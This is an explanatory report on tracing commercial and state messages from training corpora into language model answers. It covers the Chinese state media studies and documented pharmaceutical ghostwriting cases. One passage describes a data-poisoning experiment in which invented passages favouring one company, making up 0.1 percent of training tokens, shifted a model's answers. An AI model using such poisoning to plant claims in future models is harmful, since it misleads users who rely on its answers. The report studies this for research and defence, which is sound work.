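# Tracing Marketing Messages from Training Data into Language Model Answers

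## What it means to trace a marketing message into a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write from trillions of words of text, most of it from the web. Companies wrote or paid for some of that text to sell things. Examples include advertisements, sponsored health sites, and medical journal articles that a hired writer drafted and academics signed. Tracing a marketing message into a model means establishing whether that message changed the model's answers, and by what path.

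The editorial *Rethinking Serotonin in Depression* opens with a 22-year-old patient who asks whether a "chemical imbalance" explains her depression. It argues that research does not support the idea. If she asked a chatbot instead, and it told her that depression comes from low serotonin, how could anyone show that the answer came from marketing?

People now hear this explanation in many places, so the chatbot may not have learned it from the drug companies that used it to advertise antidepressants. Schroder, Tovey and colleagues (2025), in *Where do “chemical imbalance” beliefs come from?*, asked more than 1,200 American college students where they had heard it. The students mentioned a class 443 times, the internet and other media 342 times, friends and other people 219 times, and doctors, therapists or other healthcare providers 200 times. All of these sources have written counterparts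 on the web, such as lecture notes, news stories, forum posts and clinic leaflets, and any of them could have supplied the chatbot's sentence. The people who wrote these texts may or may not have picked up the explanation from advertising.

### From web page to chatbot

Most AI companies do not release their training data. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team assembled it.

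The raw material came mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages downloaded by an automated program called a crawler. The team started with 252.6 billion documents and ran them through a curation pipeline, the series of steps that turns crawled pages into training text. Filters for spam, very short pages, garbled text and languages other than English left 38.8 billion documents, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. Deduplication keeps roughly one copy of a press release that ran word for word on a thousand sites, but if a contractor reworded the release a thousand times, many versions may survive, because the software looks for shared wording rather than shared meaning.

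Next, the team scored each remaining page for quality with a small classifier, dropped the low scorers and repeated some of the best pages up to seven times. The classifier had learned to judge quality from example texts, including answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The score doesn't take into account whether a page is true or who funded it, so a clear, friendly account of serotonin on a drug company's website could score well.

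The finished pretraining corpus held about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Web pages made up 76.1 percent, academic documents 13.6 percent, and code and mathematics nearly all the rest. Ghostwritten journal articles, which a company or its contractor writes and other people sign, would most likely have entered the corpus through the academic documents.

In pretraining, the model reads this corpus and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text with tokens w₁ to w_T, training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the loss

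L = − Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}),

which is large whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. If many pages continue "depression is caused by a chemical" with "imbalance", training raises the probability of "imbalance" in that position. The loss contains no term for who wrote the page or why. A page that debunks the phrase also trains the model on the phrase, though together with the words that rebut it.

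The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. After a shorter round of training on 100 billion selected tokens, the Olmo team turned it into an assistant through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimization then uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training favours those that score well. Much of the material in these later stages comes from other language models, so a message could also come from a model that had learned it earlier.

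### Beliefs, explanations and framing

To show that a message reached a model, an investigator has to define what that would look like in the model's answers. Here, a model belief is a claim that the model states, or rates as more likely than competing claims, across many wordings and contexts. The term implies nothing about inner experience. Whether language models have beliefs at all is disputed, as *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, acknowledges, but tracing does not need to settle that question.

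Tracing a message requires asking each question in many wordings because one answer proves little. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on carefully checked paraphrases of the same questions and found that the models often answered one version correctly and another wrongly, even when there was no randomness in how they chose their words.

There is still something stable to measure, at least in strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different prompts to models about each of 500 cases in three areas, one of which was the decision whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers to a case. For a yes-or-no prompt j their model is

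logit Pr(yes on prompt j) = a_j + b_j · logit(z),

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), and a_j and b_j describe how that prompt turns the hidden number into an answer. For highly capable models, a value of z inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 a perfect ranking. Weaker models did much worse. For them, talk of a single belief may not be very useful.

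Strength is also different from stability. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define the stability of a claim P as the share of other statements x, among those the model does not reject, for which the probability of P given x stays above the model's threshold for belief. Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for statements about where cities are and 0.71 for statements about what medicines treat, so medical claims fell below the threshold more often when other statements were taken as given.

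The result also depends on the task the model is given. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on invented documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. An investigator who tried only one of these tasks would have missed the other behavior.

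A belief, in this sense, concerns which claim the model favours. An explanation also includes the causes the model names, the order in which it lists the options, and what it omits. Framing is the choice of causes, comparisons, words and omissions through which a text presents its subject, and it can mislead even when every sentence is true. For example, a chatbot might correctly deny that low serotonin causes depression but, when asked what might help, begin with medication, talk at length about brain chemistry and never mention psychotherapy. It would pass a true-or-false test, but the slant would still matter to a patient because, as Schroder and colleagues note, drugs and psychotherapy work about equally well in most cases of depression. Marketing often works through this kind of emphasis, which a trace limited to false claims will miss.

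### The five links

A full trace has to establish five things: that the message had a commercial origin, that it appears in the training corpus, that it appears in the model's answers, that the training text affected those answers, and that no other route accounts for them. No published study appears to have established all five for a named commercial campaign.

Tracing a message to a commercial origin requires archival evidence. Good evidence would be a company's own papers, such as a contract with a writing firm or a plan listing the key messages for its articles, together with the resulting texts. A rise in a phrase's use during a sales campaign is much weaker evidence. Schroder and colleagues point out that "chemical imbalance" became much more common in books after the new antidepressants arrived, not after the early research on brain chemicals. That makes marketing a plausible driver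 of the phrase's popularity, but it does not identify a specific paid text. The claim of commercial origin fails if the company merely repeated wording from an independent source.

Showing that a message is present in the corpus requires finding a copy or paraphrase of it in the finished training data. Finding it on the live web or in the raw crawl is not enough, because much of that text never reaches the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines programmatic advertisements, which an automated auction places on a page as it loads. Common Crawl saves the page before the auction runs, so the archive contains an empty slot where the advertisement would have been. A banner campaign that millions of people saw may therefore have left no words in the corpus by this route. A match can also mislead if the matching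 page quotes the message in order to attack it.

A message is present in the answers if the model reproduces the message itself, not just its topic, without the question leading it there. The link fails if the message appears under one wording of the question but not another. Investigators with access to the base model should test it as well as the finished assistant. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions and reports that post-training changes how models turn their internal representations into answers. A message might therefore be detectable in the base model but absent from the assistant's answers.

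The next step is to establish the causal effect, which a correlation between corpus and answers cannot do. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing two models trained identically, except that only one was trained on the text. Graf and colleagues ran such a comparison with short invented passages that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Pfizer over Moderna. When these passages made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion weights chose the favoured company in 71.5 percent of tests, against 52.5 percent for a model trained without them. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 percent. Promotional text can therefore shift a model's answers, and post-training can undo most of the shift, though these models were tiny by commercial standards and the passages were blunter than most real marketing. If both models give the same answer, the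 experiment has found no effect of the removed text, but hundreds of paraphrases left in the training data may have had the same influence, which is a reason to remove a campaign's texts as a group.

Even when an experiment has proven an effect, a particular chatbot may have got the sentence from somewhere else. Ruling out other routes is probably the hardest part, as a study of brand recommendations shows. Models answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) found such a switch in 26 of 42 product categories across 102 models. Praise for Brooks on the web, some of it paid for, may explain part of this, since base models already leaned towards the recommended brands in sentences phrased as advice. But in three open training pipelines the main shift came later, at preference optimization, which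 raised the share of the recommended brands by 11 to 24 percentage points. The preference data contained almost no brands. In 260,000 pairs from Olmo 3, Parikh found the recommended brand in three of the preferred answers and one of the rejected ones.

Parikh suspects that the change came from the other models that judged which answers were better. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers for Tulu 3, another open model, and preference optimization moved Tulu's picks 8 points towards GPT-4o's own favourites. This evidence is only suggestive, because the search could not rule out indirect associations in the data. Still, an investigator who searched the pretraining corpus for praise of Brooks would have found some and might have stopped there, missing the stage at which the answer changed most.

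Textbooks further complicate the serotonin case because they may be part of the marketing explanation or an alternative to it. A textbook passage passed on the campaign's message if its author relied on company-sponsored articles, but it is a separate source if the author drew on older research. The wording alone often does not show which happened, so the investigator has to go back to the documents.

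### What commercial persuasion is not

Commercial persuasion is text that a party produces or pays for and that benefits that party if readers believe the message, whether or not the message is true. A model can also make errors that don't come from commercial persuasion, such as misstating an accurate source or repeating an honest mistake that nobody profits from.

Deliberate data poisoning differs from ordinary marketing because it targets models. The attackers Graf and colleagues consider plant text on other people's web pages so that future models will produce particular claims. A copywriter promoting an antidepressant in the 1990s was writing for doctors and patients, and any influence on a later chatbot was a side effect. The two can overlap, as when a company floods comment sections with praise of its product partly in the hope that models will learn it.

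Other commercial influence acts when the model answers, without changing its weights. An operator can instruct a chatbot to promote sponsored products, as Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did in experiments with shoppers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. A chatbot may also search the web and repeat what it finds. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of how models treat brands, separated retrieval from learning by running the same kind of test with search on and off, and found a preference for popular brands in both conditions. Tests that allow search should record whether the model used it, since Claude Opus 5.5 did not search once when Parikh gave it web access and asked for recommendations in all 42 categories. A message that persists with search off and no promotional instructions is a candidate for tracing to the training data.

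### Origin and truth

If all five links held for the serotonin sentence, they would show where it came from but not whether it is true. A company can hire a ghostwriter to report a well-run trial of a drug that works. Concealing the ghostwriter wrongs the reader, but the result is still correct. Independent researchers can also be mistaken. Scientists were testing simple chemical theories of depression in the 1960s and 1970s, before the drugs that made the idea famous, and their studies failed to support those theories. The case against the serotonin sentence rests on evidence about serotonin, and it would be just as strong if no company had ever repeated the sentence.

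A text's commercial origin is a reason to check it more carefully, particularly for omissions. Someone paid to promote a drug can choose which true findings to report, and a reader who checks each sentence will find nothing wrong. But commercial text shouldn't all be treated as false and removed from training data, because some of it includes unfavorable facts. For example, the leaflet in a box of antidepressants is also the manufacturer's text, and it lists the side effects.

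## A trace already carried out: Chinese state media in chatbot answers

A group of social scientists has traced a government's campaign through most of the five links, though nobody has traced a company's through all of them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the Chinese state's control of its media already makes chatbots more favourable to the Chinese government. They think this effect has so far been unintended, since the state was writing for Chinese readers.

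OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so no outsider can trace a newspaper article into ChatGPT. The team therefore based its argument on six studies, some using open data and models and others using commercial chatbots.

### From the script to the corpus

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party sends newspapers scripted articles to print. Some of the same researchers had earlier estimated which of about 10 million newspaper articles came from such scripts, which gave the team 530,694 articles published between 2012 and 2022. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news. Together, these formed the seed set, the texts known (or, for the scripted articles, predicted) to come from the campaign.

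Study 1 looked for these texts in CulturaX, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, which contains about 189 million Chinese documents. The team broke each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared documents by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a and b list how often each sequence occurs in the two documents. The result is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no sequence in common. The team counted a match from 0.2 upwards. If two documents each contain 500 different sequences, they reach 0.2 by sharing 100 of them. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs by hand. Of those between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6 percent involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other put it at 94.8 percent.

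About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text. The share depended heavily on the subject. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3.28 and 23.98 percent matched, depending on the keyword, while pages about soccer or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. An investigator tracing a drug campaign should likewise calculate the campaign's share of the pages about that drug, because its share of the whole corpus will look negligible.

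Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would have left most of the matching text in place. The team's list of such sites was incomplete, and the true share may be higher, but the other sources included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Most matching pages shared passages with the state articles rather than reprinting them, and many combined several unrelated texts. The authors think that standard official phrases had spread across the Chinese web.

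Study 1 shows that wording from Chinese state media survives cleaning and deduplication in CulturaX, a real training corpus. It can't show who copied whom, and CulturaX is not the corpus used to train ChatGPT or Claude.

### Signs of the text in commercial models

Study 2 tested the commercial models indirectly. A model is unlikely to complete an unusual sentence word for word unless it trained on that sentence. The team used a regression that keeps only the strongest predictors to pick 20-word phrases, about 1,000 typical of the state articles and about 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase, with randomness turned off. A phrase counted as memorized if fewer than 40 percent of the characters needed changing to turn the model's ending into the real one.

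The models had memorized between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. One might object that official language is so formulaic that a model could guess the endings. To check, the team counted how each opening continued in a sample of about 9.5 million Chinese documents and calculated its entropy,

H = − Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the share of cases with ending x. Entropy is zero if an opening always continues in the same way. The median was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the web phrases, many of which were website disclaimers. Guessing should therefore have favoured the web phrases.

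The team also tested the models on random three-sentence passages from articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models reproduced 37 different passages between them, so their training data probably included the articles themselves as well as stock phrases. That text may have come from foreign outlets quoting Chinese news. A model that can recite a party slogan may still call China an autocracy, so memorization is weak evidence about the model's answers.

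### Training a model on the scripts

To measure the effect on answers, the team needed to change a model's training data. In Study 3 they took Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion weights and very little Chinese in its original training data, and continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
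- random web pages from CulturaX, with anything resembling the state articles removed

Each version then received the same post-training, mostly in English, and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer of a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training. It judged the answers of the version trained on 6,400 examples of scripted news more favourable almost 80 percent of the time.

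All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, including the random web pages. Without controls, the team would have credited the scripts with an effect that Chinese text has in general. The web pages control for language, but most are not news and many have nothing to do with politics. The unscripted articles are the strongest control because they share the language, period, news format and roughly the topics of the scripted articles. The scripted articles still had a larger effect, which is the best evidence in the paper that the scripting matters and not only the subject.

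When asked whether China is an autocracy, for example, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

The control may overstate the state's influence in one way and understate it in another. The topic categories were broad, such as "business and finance" or "local politics", so a scripted article and its partner could still cover quite different subjects, which may explain some of the remaining difference. The state also controls the newspapers that printed the unscripted articles, so subtracting their effect probably removes part of the state's influence.

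A referee for *Nature* raised the broader objection that a small model trained almost entirely on propaganda will repeat it, whereas commercial models learn from a mixture that includes neutral and critical text. Waight and colleagues replied that state text makes up a fairly large share of the corpus's text on Chinese leaders and institutions, but they conceded that a realistic version of the test would require access inside the companies. The objection is fair about the size of the effect. The model was also trained on the scripts near the end of its training, and later text tends to have more influence. Graf and colleagues, who mixed their promotional passages into ordinary text, found that most of the shift disappeared after fine-tuning.

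In further checks, the effect appeared again in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, which supports the result. It became weaker when the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that thorough post-training in Chinese could reduce it.

### Comparing answers across languages

The Llama experiment also suggested a test for commercial models. Training on scripted news changed answers most in Chinese, followed by Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese. If commercial models had learned from state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Outsiders cannot get a copy of GPT-4o trained without Chinese state media, but they can ask GPT-4o the same question in both languages and use the English answer as the baseline.

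In Study 4 the team put political questions to commercial models in both languages and translated the answers, so that judges read each pair in one language without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared pairs from GPT-3.5. They judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries. A language model also judged answers to a larger set of questions. For questions about China, it rated the originally Chinese answer more favourable in 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus.

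The questions about other countries test whether a model is simply more polite in Chinese. Answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear preference, so general politeness does not explain the gap. But people who write in Chinese may feel more warmly towards China regardless of what state media publish, and post-training may work differently in the two languages. Study 4 cannot separate these explanations from the influence of state media.

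Many of the team's questions were also blunter than people's usual prompts, such as whether a named leader is a dictator. In Study 5, the team therefore used 822 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The Chinese answers were again more favourable. It is less clear how often this affects anyone. The team estimates that about 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat opened with a prompt about Chinese politics, and nearly half of those prompts asked for writing, such as a school essay, rather than information or an opinion.

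China might still be a special case, so Study 6 covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. The government of such a country can influence much of what is written in that language. The team asked 4,941 questions in the national language and in English and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more the national-language answers favoured the country and its government. The pattern also appeared when the team used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and when it used other measures of media freedom. It mostly disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China, so answers in the languages of less free countries are not flattering about every country.

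This is still a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. Part of it may also come from newspapers in free countries, which compete for readers by publishing bad news about their own governments. That would lower the scores in those countries, in addition to any increase that a controlled press causes elsewhere.

The authors acknowledge that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own", but argue that state influence on training data explains the six results together better than any other explanation. For example, patriotism among Chinese writers could account for the language gap, but it poorly explains why scripted articles changed Llama's answers more than unscripted ones from the same press. This is a reasonable argument that an effect exists. It does not establish how large the effect is in a commercial model, because nobody has removed state media from the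 training data of GPT-4o or Claude and checked how much of the gap remains.

Most of the commercial models in the paper are now old, and the team has repeated Studies 2, 4 and 6 on newer ones. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, newer and larger models complete more of the test phrases, and they still complete state phrases more often than ordinary web phrases. The second result is more telling, because larger models memorize more text of every kind. An article on the website Good Authority reports the same pattern in the country comparison for GPT-5.5, which covered 38 countries. The training experiment has no update beyond Llama 3.1, so the direct evidence of cause still comes from small models.

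### What carries over to companies

Waight and colleagues write that their argument applies to any large institution, including companies, but they did not test it on any company. They expect the influence to be strongest where an institution produces a large share of the text on a subject, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and largely confined to one country. A drug company may produce much of the text about its own drug and repeat the same message for years, but it rarely dominates the text written in any language, especially English.

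The researchers also tested one case outside the news media, the official timetables for childhood vaccinations in 59 countries. They asked models, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive a given dose. Where the national timetable differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the national answer in an estimated 8 percent of cases if 60 percent of the language's speakers lived in the country, and in 16.8 percent if 98 percent did. Health ministries can apparently influence model answers too, though they are also state institutions. The models most often gave the American timetable, at least half the time even for doses on which the country's own advice differed.

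That result means the language comparison could miss a company's most successful marketing campaigns. If a marketing message becomes the standard explanation in English, models may repeat it in every language, and the comparison will show no gap.

Companies also lack the power to censor. A company can withhold its own unfavourable trial results, but it can't remove critics' pages from the web, so a corpus will usually contain lawsuits, news investigations and independent reviews of its product. A commercial message will therefore probably affect answers less than China's messages do, and a test needs enough questions to detect a small shift.

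Someone tracing a company's messages would have to replace most of the team's materials. The best substitute for the government's scripts is the internal documents that companies have had to hand over in lawsuits, which can show which articles a company commissioned and what messages it wanted in them. Searching for five-word overlaps worked well for China because official phrases change little from one text to the next. Copywriters and journal authors reword what they are given, so a search for a company's message also has to find paraphrases.

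The completion test needs wording specific to the campaign. "Chemical imbalance" is far too common. A full sentence from a ghostwritten article would be distinctive, but it may have appeared in only one journal, and models mostly memorize text that recurs many times. The model could therefore fail to complete the sentence even if the article was in the training data.

The matched control carries over better. Its commercial version would be a set of independent articles about the same drug, matched by year, length and type. The topics would have to match more closely than in the Chinese study, ideally down to the individual claim, such as how well the drug works or what side effects it has. Unlike the Chinese state, the company would not control the comparison articles, although their authors may have picked up its message elsewhere.

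The language comparison has no equally good replacement. If a company promoted a drug heavily in one country and hardly at all in another with a different language, an investigator could compare answers in the two languages, but only if the message had not spread between them. An investigator could also compare similar drugs with different advertising budgets, as Study 6 compared countries with different levels of press freedom. But companies may spend more on drugs that work better, and a model could favour those drugs for that reason. Real users' questions are the easiest part to replace, because patients often ask chatbots about medicines.

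Without a reliable language comparison, the case against a company would depend more on training experiments, which require a model whose full training corpus is public.

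## Proving commercial origin: ghostwritten medical papers

A ghostwritten paper lists only the academics who signed it, so proof of its commercial origin usually has to come from the company's files. Some of the most detailed files to become public are about Prempro, the drug company Wyeth's hormone pill for menopausal women.

More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued Wyeth over breast cancers that developed in women taking Prempro, and their lawyers obtained emails, meeting notes and drafts from the company and its contractors. The journal *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* asked the court to unseal this material, and a federal judge in Arkansas agreed in July 2009, as the journal's editors describe in *Ghostwriting* (2009). *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) uses the roughly 1,500 documents to compare what Wyeth planned with what journals printed. Fugh-Berman had been a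 paid expert witness for the women, but the documents are online and anyone can check her quotations.

### How a publication plan works

Publication planning means deciding in advance which articles about a drug should appear, in which journals, and with which key messages. Wyeth's marketing department met monthly to discuss this and hired outside firms, chiefly DesignWrite, to write the articles.

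A DesignWrite employee wrote a first draft and sent it to Wyeth. The academic who would sign the paper received it only after the firm had worked Wyeth's comments into a second draft. Any comments from the academic went into a third draft, which DesignWrite helped submit to a journal. When the journal's reviewers objected, DesignWrite's writers drafted replies. One reviewer wanted to revise a sentence about the absence of a definitive causal link between estrogen and breast cancer, and the writers called the suggestion "not justified" in their reply.

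In medical ghostwriting, one person wrote a paper and another was named as its author. In November 2003, a DesignWrite employee emailed Wyeth about a manuscript on another of Wyeth's hormone products. The employee explained that staff had already reviewed the manuscripts, but this one could not move forward until someone supplied authors for it.

DesignWrite charged $25,000 for each of four reports on clinical trials and $20,000 for a review article, a price that later rose to $25,000. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the academics for signing. Between 1997 and 2003 the firm produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on Wyeth's hormone products. In 2002, after bad publicity about the drugs, Wyeth's management asked for at least one positive study a month.

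Review articles were especially useful because the writer of a review chooses which studies to discuss and how to weigh them. According to a planning presentation, reviews could carry messages to "fill the gaps not addressed by current studies". They also offered a way around the US ban on drug companies promoting drugs for uses that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, because the FDA does not treat journal articles as promotion.

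### One paper, from meeting to print

At a planning meeting on June 15, 2000, attendees discussed a paper that would question whether progestins cause breast cancer, and someone suggested John Eden as its author. Manufacturers added progestins to the estrogen in pills like Prempro because estrogen alone increases the risk of cancer of the womb lining. The ghostwriter then received a project assignment form listing what to discuss, including "why progestins may not be responsible" for breast cancer in women on hormone therapy.

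In May 2003 the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* published "Progestins and breast cancer" under Eden's name. According to the article, the epidemiological results were inconsistent, and studies of biological mechanisms had "not provided a physiologic foundation to implicate progestin" in the disease.

This is about as strong as evidence of commercial origin gets. The message appears in the company's planning notes almost three years before it appears in print, and the instruction to the writer connects the two. Eden may well have agreed with the message, since the planners had good reason to pick an academic who already believed it.

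Between the meeting and the publication, the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomized trial in healthy women, reported results on estrogen combined with a progestin. According to Fugh-Berman, the treatment increased the risk of breast cancer and stroke, failed to prevent cardiovascular disease, and reduced fractures. Later analyses also found a higher risk of dementia. A doctor who read only the sentence about progestin might have doubted a risk that the trial had already found. The trial does not directly refute that sentence, however, because it tested both hormones together and could not show which one was responsible.

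Other messages in the campaign made broader claims, which are easier to compare with the trial.

| Subject | Planned message | Published version | Women's Health Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | The evidence for an increased risk "is weak" (2001) | Any increase in risk "must be small" (2001) | Risk increased |
| Heart disease | Demonstrate benefits in several disorders, including cardiovascular disease (1997) | Epidemiological studies consistently support a protective effect (2000) | No prevention of cardiovascular disease |
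| Alzheimer's disease | The same 1997 plan | Most observational evidence indicates that hormones limit the degeneration that may lead to it (2002) | Risk of dementia increased, in later analyses |
| Bone loss | The same 1997 plan | Hormone therapy protects bone health (2001) | Fewer fractures |

The marketing message about bones was true, but a handout for patients put it in the same sentence as possible protection against heart disease and Alzheimer's. A test of whether a chatbot repeats that sentence would have to check each claim separately, since the chatbot could be right about bones and wrong about the rest.

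Fugh-Berman's most telling example of commercial influence concerns raloxifene, a competitor's osteoporosis drug. Raloxifene is a selective estrogen receptor modulator, or SERM. A ghostwritten 1999 article, signed by an academic named Curtis, raised doubts about the whole class. But Wyeth was developing its own SERM, and the planners decided that DesignWrite should suggest that future SERMs might be better. In 2001, a second article signed by Curtis described future generations of these drugs as "eagerly anticipated". An independent expert could have written either article, but the change between them followed Wyeth's business plans.

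### Other drugs, other techniques

Most of the Wyeth papers that Fugh-Berman lists are reviews and commentaries, which interpret other people's results. The disputed paper on the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil), by contrast, reports a clinical trial. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, ran the trial, known as Study 329, in adolescents with major depression. The paper, published in 2001, concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective".

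McHenry (2010) recounts in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* that Sally Laden, who worked for a medical communications firm, drafted the report from a summary of the trial's results. The report named 22 authors and thanked Laden in a footnote for editorial assistance. *What's in a name?*, Levin's article on ghostwriting, quotes an internal document whose unnamed writer considered it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug's efficacy had not been demonstrated.

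*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial data, which GSK had provided. The 275 participants had taken paroxetine, a placebo or an older antidepressant for eight weeks. On the main depression scale, scores fell by an average of 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, and the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant (P = 0.20). Paroxetine did no better than placebo on any outcome the company had specified in advance. The paroxetine group also had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

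The finding on harms depends partly on judgment. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the reanalysis drew on original case records for 34 percent of the participants, and the team reclassified some events, such as "mood lability", as suicidality. Two members of the team had also worked for people suing GSK. The finding on efficacy is harder to dispute because it uses the company's own outcomes and data.

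The original report had been cited 451 times by October 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). That year the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers without withdrawing the article. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit that sought a retraction. The ruling concerned the plaintiff's right to sue and did not address the science. The journal's review was still under way in April, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). A curation pipeline that removed only retracted papers would therefore have kept this one.

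The manufacturer of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug sold as Neurontin, commissioned articles about unapproved uses, including pain and psychiatric conditions. Fugh-Berman and Siwek (2011) report in *Compromising the Medical Literature* that it paid communications firms up to $18,000 for each publication, and that the people who signed received $1,000. Researchers later matched seven published articles to this sponsorship. McHenry reports that four had favourable conclusions and three were neutral, so paying for an article doesn't always get a company's message into it.

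Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx until it withdrew the drug in 2004. A published report of a Merck trial of the drug left out the deaths of some participants. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, later told *The New York Times* that Merck had designed, funded and run the trial and had written the initial paper. An omission like this leaves no phrase to search for in a training corpus, so an investigator can find it only by comparing the published report with the trial's records.

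### How common the practice was

*Ghost Management* (Sismondo, 2007) provides the best estimate for a single drug. The psychiatrist David Healy, a member of the Study 329 team, had used a lawsuit to obtain a list of 85 manuscripts on the antidepressant sertraline (Zoloft) that a communications firm was coordinating for the manufacturer, Pfizer. The list tracked drafts, submissions and requests for revision, and gave the author of four papers as "TBD" (to be determined).

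Sismondo compared the 85 manuscripts with the articles on sertraline published between 1998 and 2000. The medical database Medline contained 479 articles with the drug's name as a keyword and 211 with it in the title, so the firm managed 18 percent of the literature by the first count and 40 percent by the second.

That range is probably somewhat high, because it assumes that journals published all 85 manuscripts in those three years. McHenry counts 55 that appeared in leading journals in that period, which would lower the range to 11 to 26 percent, though some of the others may have appeared in lesser journals. The list also does not establish who drafted each paper, since managing a paper isn't the same as writing it.

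Surveys of authors cover more of medicine, but they count honorary authors as well as ghost authors. Among more than 800 articles from 1996, 29 percent had a ghost author, an honorary author or both. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* (Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry, 2012) reports a figure of 21 percent for 630 articles that six leading journals published in 2008. An honorary author signs without contributing enough, often with no company involved, as when a junior colleague adds a head of department's name out of deference.

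*Transgression in scientific communication* reports that in 1996, 19 percent of articles had honorary authors, 11 percent had ghost authors, and 2 percent had both. By 2008 the share with ghost authors had fallen significantly, but the share with honorary authors had not changed. Both surveys relied on authors to report on their own papers, and those who had put their names on a company's draft had little reason to admit it.

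A Danish study avoided this problem by comparing the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials, approved by ethics committees in 1994 and 1995, with the resulting publications. It found evidence of ghost authorship in 75 percent of the trials (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 87 percent). But many of the missing names belonged to company statisticians. Leaving them off the author list denies them credit, but it doesn't show that a marketing department shaped the text.

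None of these figures is the share of medical papers that carry a planned marketing message. No one has measured that.

Companies also influence studies before anyone writes them up. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled earlier comparisons and found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable results and conclusions more often than other studies. Standard bias checks did not explain the difference. In a later article, *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Sismondo lists design choices that could produce it, including the comparison drug, doses, patients and trial length. For example, a company can compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's. A writer can report such a trial accurately and still leave readers with too high an opinion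 of the drug. Sponsorship bias occurs in openly written papers as well as ghostwritten ones, so its size is not a measure of the effect of ghostwriting.

### The industry's defence

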